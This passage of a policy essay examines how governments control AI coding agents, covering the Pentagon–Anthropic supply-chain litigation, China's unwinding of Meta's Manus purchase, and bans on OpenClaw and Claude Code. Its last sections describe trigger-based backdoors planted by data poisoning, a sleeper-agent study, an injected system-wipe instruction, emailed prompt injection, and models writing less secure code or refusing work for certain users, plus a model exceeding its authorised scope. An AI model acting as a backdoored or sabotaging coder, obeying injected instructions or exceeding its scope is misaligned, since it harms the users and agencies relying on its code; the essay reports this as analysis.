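For a short cut-off, switching quickly matters more than having an excellent substitute. An agency can switch faster if it has already signed a second contract, run its tests on the second model and settled the legal questions. For a six-month cut-off, the quality of the substitute matters more, because the better substitute saves 696 changes and a fast switch saves only 70.

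Most users in June could do better than any row of this table, because Opus 4.8 was available from the same supplier. If an agency could switch at once and the older model was 90% as productive, it would lose only 36 changes in 18 days. It would lose more if several suppliers stopped at the same time. This is plausible, because the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. An agency outside that group might have to rely on an older model or an open-weight one.

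Many of the lost changes are only delayed, because the agency can make them once its agents return. But reviewers must then check the backlog as well as their usual work. If they can handle 10% more than normal, or 100 extra changes a month, clearing a backlog of 192 takes nearly two months. That delay may be acceptable for a new website feature, but much less so for a patch to a flaw attackers already know about.

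The calculation also assumes that people keep making exactly 400 changes a month. If an agency's programmers could write 10 of the 20 missing changes each day, the agency would lose 60 changes in the first six days instead of 120. Programmers who had stopped reading the agents' code years earlier might write none of the missing changes, and their own 400 could fall too.

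## How far does Washington control the companies?

The US government can quickly take customers away from an AI company, but its power to make a company build or sell something the company objects to is much less proven. The clearest test came in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two conditions on military use of its models. In late November, Anthropic had kept both conditions, and the Pentagon was still keeping Claude out of its combat work.

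### Six levers

Officials have six main ways to influence an AI company, and only the first four carry legal force.

| Lever | Legal basis | What it can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Contract and procurement law | Conditions of sale to the government | A company can decline the business |
| Supply-chain risk designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Removal of a product from defence systems and contract work | Does not cover a contractor's unrelated business |
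| Export licences | Export Control Reform Act | Withholding a model from foreign nationals | Cannot make a company supply anyone |
| Defense Production Act | Act of 1950 | Priority for defence orders, and information | May not extend to changing a model |
| Early access | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing, since companies volunteer | A company can decline |
| Informal requests | None | Nothing | Depends on the company's wish to stay on good terms |

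Washington needs no special statute to ask for the purchasing terms it wants, because any buyer can do that. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It describes a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. This requirement puts pressure only on companies that want the contract. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, so the company risked about $100 million a year by refusing the clause.

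An export order restricts who may receive a model. The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off users within hours, but an order like that cannot make a company supply the Pentagon.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving Washington control of the companies. It lets the President require a company to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers. It also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to make companies report on their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Whether the Act could make a company change a model is much less clear. If a condition exists only in a contract, officials could perhaps order the product on other terms. If the model itself refuses the work, the company would have to train a different one, which is a much bigger demand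 than filling the Pentagon's orders first.

### The demand and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers with looser terms of use than the public version. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon did not seem to regard these limits as a danger at the time, since it cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

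In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil, and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about that, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give Americans little protection against such surveillance.

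Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or limits a supplier's products in national-security work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because they treat Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

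Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and others began cutting ties within days.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The case for it rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

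### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If it could, that would be a very good reason to stop using Claude. A model company can do either to an ordinary hosted customer like the bank.

Once Anthropic hands over Claude Gov, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Each new version must pass tests by the department and its cloud providers before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered no evidence against this account and changed its argument, saying that the real risk was a "poisoned" update. So the Pentagon already controlled execution on its own systems, while Anthropic kept control of development, including what the next model will refuse to do.

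The Pentagon could point to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The other incident concerned an overseas military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation to a software supplier. He identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

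A commander could reasonably want a second supplier after these incidents, because a model trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse one it should carry out, and tests before deployment cannot cover every request. But the incidents are very weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and the administration appealed within days, as Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

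Her case concerned § 3252, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition, and that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not first given the company a chance to respond. Her permanent injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, but the Pentagon may still choose another AI supplier.

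The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court never suspended the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling in April to manage how the military obtains AI during a war in order to spare one company financial harm. The United States had been fighting Iran since shortly after the dispute began.

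On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, take data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent because it appears alongside these other acts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed, holding that the test is what a supplier does to its product's function, whatever the reason. Training Claude to refuse certain tasks therefore counts as manipulation, even though Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good.

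Katsas also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He directly contradicted Judge Lin on free speech. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its public statements.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" covers practically every AI company, because all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. In California, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Together, these points suggest that whether a supplier counts as a supply-chain risk now depends much more on its willingness to sign the Pentagon's terms than on its technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that Congress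 was worried about things like sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk designation.

In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer makes the same point with examples from outside AI. It asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company if it threatened to cut off a customer who did not pay. The majority's partial answer, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was to resolve ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Deference makes sense when a general wants Claude taken out of a weapon, but it seems a poor reason to read one verb so broadly that an ordinary disagreement over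 terms becomes a security threat.

### What the designation still does

The surviving designation is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. It covers the use of Anthropic's products in work for the Pentagon, and contractors have to remove them only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

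Suppose a contractor's programmers use Claude Code to write targeting software, while its personnel office uses Claude to draft job advertisements. The programmers might have to switch to another agent, and the company might have to report any Anthropic product that its suppliers use in the same work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer would settle case by case whether the personnel office could keep Claude.

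Most of the financial pressure on Anthropic came from the bans that Judge Lin blocked. The company estimated that restoring the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government did not rebut the figure. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement. Because an injunction protected Anthropic from the worst effects of its designation, its refusal to give way doesn't show that a company can easily withstand one.

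Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The company's central argument is that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

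Such petitions usually fail, but this one is supported by a dissent and a conflicting ruling in California, and the D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, concluded from that record on 20 November that a rehearing was likely. Unless the court acted in the last days of November, the petition was still undecided at the start of December, with the FASCSA designation in force and the wider bans blocked.

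While the lawyers argued, other officials were seeking access to Anthropic's newest model. After the company announced Mythos Preview in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and the White House budget office began writing rules so that agencies could use it. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, were already deploying it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch security flaws. If officials wanted Anthropic's software to check their own, it is hard to believe they thought the company might sabotage it. A simpler explanation is that the Pentagon thought it could replace Claude but the government was not yet sure it could replace Mythos.

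### Early access, requests and the accord

The executive order of 2 June 2026 asks for up to 30 days' early access to certain models. It gives officials a chance to test the models for dangerous abilities and some control of oversight, but no power to stop a release. The national-security memorandum issued with the order does not bind the companies either, because a presidential memorandum instructs agencies. Its strong language about AI mainly shows those agencies how seriously to take the subject.

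A company might agree to early access because the NSA's testers could find problems its own staff had missed. Refusing also carries a risk. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5, so a company that declines a voluntary test may later face a compulsory order from officials who know less about the model. The main drawback of agreeing is delay. If a company held back a model for the full 30 days, and time horizons double every four months, a rival that released immediately could by then offer a horizon about 19% longer.

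The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply, but the government also grants export licences and awards defence contracts. Informal requests let officials act quickly without publishing their reasons, but they leave a customer who cannot get the model with no order to challenge in court.

On 29 September, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

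On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton is also Director of National Intelligence, which gives him access to people who understand the models. It also means the official who leads on AI policy heads the intelligence agencies, which are eager customers for the same models. He may be able to persuade companies to do a lot, but the accord itself gives him no way to punish one that breaks its promises.

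### What the companies can refuse

A company's terms of use restrict a customer only as far as the company can enforce them. Anthropic can detect and block forbidden uses of a model it hosts, but with Claude Gov it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word, except where it had trained the model to refuse. Companies can also turn customers away, as Anthropic did with Chinese-owned firms, or stop supplying them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

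The companies have the most freedom over what they train and release. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Apart from an untested use of the Defense Production Act, Washington had no easy way to force OpenAI to release the model.

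Competition weakens all of these powers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would break with Anthropic. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", but the Pentagon no longer needed his agreement. When several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal does little to keep AI out of a weapon, even though it keeps out that company's own product.

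### Who should decide?

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. They disagree about what the government may do to a company that wants the business but sets conditions and, more fundamentally, about who should set the limits on military AI.

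The first answer to who should control these agents is the elected government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that commanders cannot plan around an important system if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. I find the democratic argument stronger in principle than this practical one, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

 

The executive's own lawyers usually decide what counts as lawful, often in secret, and in this dispute one federal judge found that the executive had broken the law. Congress, which is also elected, cannot check what it does not know about. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* carries a notice that Trump has directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work, and to coordinate with it on those requests.

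Public ownership would end the dispute between buyer and seller because the government would be both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something close to this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the government would end up running the most advanced AI project, perhaps through contracts or a joint venture, because a start-up could not be trusted with such dangerous technology. A state has an interest in owning technology it considers essential, and a public laboratory would have less reason to rush a release for revenue.

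But the same government would then train, run and inspect the agents, and no outside supplier could refuse. The public learned about the Pentagon's demand largely because a private company refused it. The government also has a poor record of producing its own software. It would have to pay the companies' owners too, and Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November, about twice the yearly US defence budget.

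The third answer leaves the decision with companies, within the law. They know best how their models fail, and a customer who dislikes their terms can go elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a practical argument made in October by seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence. They warned that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Under this approach, however, an executive can drop a condition as freely as he imposed it, and a competitor may never impose it.

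A statute would probably work better than any of these arrangements for Anthropic's two limits. Congress could require a human decision before a weapon kills, or restrict the use of AI to analyse bulk data about Americans. Congress is slow, and it might choose weaker limits than Anthropic's or none. But a law would apply to OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

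## How does China control agents, its own and foreign?

In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the American company Meta and Manus, an agent company with Chinese founders, to undo Manus's sale to Meta, which they had announced four months earlier. Chinese law makes such decisions final, so Manus could not challenge the order in court, whereas Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in two courts. The Chinese government also restricts which agents officials and state banks may install and which AI services companies may offer the public. At least one large Chinese company has itself banned an American agent.

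### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus is a general-purpose agent for tasks such as screening job applications, researching a market or writing code. The company behind it does not build its own model. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that the agent runs on Western language models, so the company's main product is a harness.

Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 developed the early version of Manus, according to an analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A related firm, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., had existed in Singapore since about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture-capital firm. That summer it moved its headquarters to Singapore. Asia Times, citing Chinese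 media, reported that Manus cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40, moved those 40 to Singapore, and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website.

American rules gave Manus a good reason to move. Since January 2025 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes how investors therefore press companies with Chinese roots to close their Chinese entities, relocate staff and stop serving Chinese customers. Each step reduces the risk of trouble with Washington, but Beijing may take it as evidence that the company is moving Chinese technology abroad.

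Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. The companies disclosed no price, but Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than $2 billion. That is roughly $19 million for each of the 105 employees Manus had at the time. Meta promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China.

### A one-line order

China's Ministry of Commerce announced in January that it would assess the deal under the laws on export control, technology transfer, data and investment. In late March, two of Manus's founders met officials in Beijing. The Wall Street Journal then reported that they had been advised not to leave the country, while the Financial Times reported a ban. The ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

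On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the NDRC's one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta said the deal had complied with the law.

The order rests on the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. A foreign investor must file for review before it takes actual control of a business in certain fields, including "important information technology" and "key technologies". Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that control can mean owning more than half of the shares or having material influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A review has up to three stages, of 15,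 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last. They may clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, officials can require them to undo it.

Meta plainly had control of Manus, but it is much less clear that an American company was investing in China by buying a Singaporean one. Chinese law covers "indirect" investment, and Chambers uses that word to reconstruct a plausible argument that it was. Manus's early research took place in Beijing, its team came from there, and the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" instead of shares in a particular company. Regulators may have treated the product, the technology and the team as one continuous business that had moved abroad. But Chambers acknowledges that the order does not set out any such test, so a founder who left Beijing with a small team and an early prototype cannot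 tell from it whether a later sale would need approval.

State-affiliated media gave the missing reasons. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects several commentaries, including one from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The commentators complained that neither company had filed for review, and warned that Meta would gain control of algorithms, data and engineers from China. They insisted that Chinese companies could still expand abroad. These explanations probably reflect official thinking, but they don't bind the NDRC in future cases.

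Zhou thinks export-control concerns were also a major factor in the order. Export controls seem a poor legal basis for it, because China's catalogue of restricted technologies has no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. A related entry covers only AI interaction interfaces designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. Morgan Lewis adds that export controls give officials no power to undo a completed sale, so the security review suited Beijing's purpose much better.

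The NDRC still had to get two companies based abroad to obey. Morgan Lewis lists several possible sources of pressure, including a buyer's business in China and the founders' families there. If the founders really could not leave China, Beijing had more influence over them than over a company with no one there.

### How the unwinding ended

When the order came, Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and some investors had received their money. Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026) reports that Meta cut off Manus's access to its internal data in June. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reports that early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, were planning that month to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

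In August, Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete data that certain users had created since the day of the Meta announcement, though they could back it up first. On 1 September Manus declared itself independent again, with its founders still in charge, but did not say where it would be based. Exame, citing AFP, reported that founders and investors had bought the company back. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, in which Tencent also invested, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

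Beijing therefore ended Meta's ownership of Manus in a little over four months, but it could not recover whatever Meta's engineers had learned from Manus. Chambers considers it almost impossible to cleanly undo the acquisition of an AI business, because returning shares is much easier than separating teams and shared data.

### What the case means for coding agents

Coding is only one of Manus's uses, so the case is indirect evidence about software-development agents. Still, a company that made only a coding agent would seem to fit "important information technology" at least as well as Manus did. An American company trying to buy such a start-up should expect the same review.

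The order concerned control of development, because it decided who could own the company that built the agent. It gave Beijing no new control over the agent's execution or oversight.

The NDRC seems to have cared more about keeping promising companies and their engineers under Chinese influence than about keeping technology from the United States. Alibaba and DeepSeek both release capable open-weight models, and a government determined to deny China's AI technology to Americans would have stopped those releases before worrying about a harness that runs on Western models.

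That influence could make Manus's product worse. If Chinese companies owned more than half of Manus, Anthropic's ownership rule would bar it from using Claude.

### Public services and office computers

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public face a different set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this lets the internet regulator stop a chatbot before its public launch.

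The rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that runs a coding agent only for its own programmers therefore doesn't need this approval, though other laws on data and network security still apply. The rules also deal largely with the content a service generates, so they are less suited to an agent whose worst mistake might be an action, such as deleting a database.

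In March 2026, Chinese officials sent notices warning government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices. OpenClaw is an agent that can read a user's messages and files and act on them. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, describes rules that varied. Some notices barred employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. One source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

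Security specialists had good reasons to worry about OpenClaw. It can access private data and communicate with the outside world, and it reads content from strangers that might contain hidden instructions. An attacker could email the agent instructions to forward confidential files. Any employer might ban such software from a payment system, whichever country it came from.

Yet several local governments, including Shenzhen's and Wuxi's, were offering subsidies to companies that built products on OpenClaw, and Tencent and Alibaba had released their own versions. The subsidies and the notices are compatible if the government wants companies to use agents widely but does not yet trust agents on its own computers. The notices gave Beijing some control over execution without requiring it to own or train anything.

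### Alibaba and Claude Code

Alibaba's dispute with Anthropic began with a letter to US senators dated 10 June 2026, in which Anthropic accused operators connected to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude through distillation. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June and said the operators were after Claude's software-engineering and reasoning abilities. The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) reports that the campaign was larger than three earlier ones combined, which Anthropic had attributed to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. As of early July, Alibaba had not commented publicly.

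The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba. If they are right, the accounts made about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 each. A programmer who uses a coding agent heavily can easily exceed that, so request counts alone might not have exposed the accounts. A company looking for distillation would want other clues, such as its users' locations.

On 30 June a Reddit user claimed to have found code in Claude Code that looked for such clues. According to the user's analysis, the program checked the computer's time zone and proxy settings (which route traffic through another machine) against two hidden lists. One list contained Chinese company networks, cloud regions and AI laboratories, including Alibaba. When the program found a match, it changed the date format and one punctuation mark in the instructions it sent to the model. These changes would let Anthropic recognise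 the user without a separate message that someone might notice.

The code had reportedly been there since 2 April. A member of the Claude Code team responded on social media that the code was meant to curb distillation and account resale, and would be removed in the next release. By 1 July the removal was reportedly under way. No independent security firm had published a full audit when The Next Web described the affair on 3 July.

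Anthropic's purpose was reasonable, but its method was hard to defend because a time zone does not distinguish someone distilling its models from an ordinary programmer in Shanghai. The code also seems to have been a weak deterrent, since the campaign Anthropic alleged took place while the code was active, though it may have helped the company detect the accounts.

Alibaba called the code a backdoor, which usually means a hidden way into a system, but the reported code only marked certain users. Still, a company that finds one undisclosed function in a program with Claude Code's access to its machines can reasonably wonder whether it contains others.

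Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) cites an Alibaba insider who said the company had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software. From 10 July, employees would have to uninstall Anthropic's models and agents and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant. Anthropic's ownership rule already barred sales to Alibaba, so the ban probably did the company little commercial harm, and it gave Qoder more users.

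### Asset, threat or bargaining chip?

The Manus order is the best evidence that Beijing treats agents as an asset. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says China is determined to keep strategic AI talent and "dual-use" intellectual property at home. Bloomberg reported in April that officials were considering a rule requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment. That same month, China's State Council, its cabinet, backed the use of AI for programming as part of a plan to expand the service sector. These policies suggest that the government wants Chinese businesses to use agents widely and to decide for itself who owns the companies that make them.

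The order may have had less to do with Manus's own value than with the example it set for other companies. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that Manus may not have been particularly strategic and that Beijing was reacting to a conspicuous case of "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company moves to Singapore to escape scrutiny. Morgan Lewis argues that a successful sale would have given other companies a way around the security review. This explanation seems right, given that Manus had no frontier model. But officials would have had little reason to object to other companies copying Manus if they had thought Chinese agent companies were unimportant.

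OpenClaw and Claude Code fit the description of a threat better, because the stated concern in both cases was what the software could see or do on a user's machine. The OpenClaw case is stronger evidence about the Chinese state, because the notices went to bodies the state controls. Alibaba itself decided to ban Claude Code, and may have done so partly in retaliation for Anthropic's letter.

There is less evidence that Beijing was using agents as a bargaining chip. The Manus order came less than a month before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing in May, and *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from the state broadcaster's affiliate Yuyuan Tantian, called the timing unusual. However, the Ministry of Commerce had announced its inquiry in January, and Beijing does not appear to have traded the order for anything, since the unwinding went ahead after Trump's visit.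 Washington also had little reason to offer concessions to get the order lifted, because some American officials and lawmakers disliked the deal too.

### Chinese and American tools

| Chinese measure | Closest American measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Security review of the Manus sale | Foreign-investment review of TikTok | The US government gave reasons, and TikTok could go to court |
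| Possible approval rule for American investment | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI | China would screen money coming in, while the US screens money going out |
| Assessment before a public launch | Early government access to new models | The Chinese assessment is compulsory |
| OpenClaw limits in state bodies | Trump's order that agencies stop using Anthropic | The Chinese notices cited security risks, while the US order followed a contract dispute |
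| Alibaba's ban on Claude Code | Anthropic's ownership rule | A customer imposed the first, a supplier the second |

TikTok is the nearest American parallel to Manus. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017. In August 2020, after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US assets. Congress later passed a law to force a sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. ByteDance reduced its stake in the US business to below 20% in January 2026, almost five and a half years after the first order. Manus left Meta in just over four months, but its owners never received a public explanation they could contest.

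Neither the Chinese nor the US government relies only on where a company is registered to decide whether to treat it as Chinese, so a company that tries to leave China can face restrictions from both. Morgan Lewis points out that Beijing's claim over Manus gives American officials a reason to regard similar companies as subject to Chinese authority even after they move. An American investor might then face US restrictions on funding such a company and a Chinese veto on selling it.

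## Can a government rely on code that an agent wrote?

Beijing's power to decide who owns an agent company does not make the code that its agents write any safer, and neither does the Pentagon's ability to run Claude Gov where Anthropic cannot reach it.

For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. CrowdStrike ran the model directly from its weights, without DeepSeek's app or servers, so DeepSeek had no way to interfere with this copy. Even so, when one prompt asked for a web application and mentioned Uyghurs, the model wrote a working program with a sign-up form and an admin panel but no login check, so anyone could open the panel and see the users' data.

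### Where a flaw comes from

The open panel could be an ordinary mistake. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time even when nothing in the prompt was political. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from coding requests and found that some of these small cuts significantly changed how likely open-weight models were to write insecure code.

The flaw could also come from training data that someone had tampered with. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026), an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, cites an experiment in which poisoning 160 of 80,000 files was enough to plant a backdoor that standard detection tools missed. The model writes the bad code only when it meets a particular trigger, and its other code looks normal.

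A supplier could also plant a flaw deliberately. In January 2024 Anthropic showed that it could train a model to write secure code until the calendar year changed and flawed code afterwards, and that the usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. An outsider could also compromise the supplier's product. In July 2025 an attacker inserted an instruction to wipe users' systems into the official release of Amazon's coding assistant, which had over 964,000 installations. Only the attacker's syntax error prevented damage.

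An admin panel without a login check looks the same to a reviewer whether the model made a mistake or was tampered with, and the reviewer can fix it without knowing which. The agency still needs to find out, because fixing the panel is enough if it was a mistake, but tampering would cast doubt on everything the model has written.

### The Booz Allen experiment

The best-known test of whether a supplier's country affects the code its models write comes from *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor. In May 2026, the company compared four Chinese models with one American model in more than 2,800 trials, in which the models wrote about 460,000 lines of code.

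Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists eight tasks. In four, the model had to write new software, such as an internal admin console, and in three it had to add a feature to an existing program. In the last, it had to audit a small program in which the testers had planted ten flaws. The testers kept the wording of each task the same but varied the system prompt, which tells the model whom it is working for. One version had the model write code "for a United States federal agency", and others named a bank in Tibet or a football fan club. Some experiments used a longer persona instead, such as a senior engineer at a US defence contractor. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

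Its analysts then used automated and manual checks to score the code for flaws an attacker could exploit, such as hard-coded passwords and outdated encryption. They also measured how often each model refused US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China. The published results cover only English prompts.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US-government user | Refusals on China-sensitive tasks |
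|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 2.3 times as high when the prompt mentioned the US government. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score overall, below the American model's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen found no backdoors and acknowledges that it has no proof of deliberate flaws.

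### How much the result can bear

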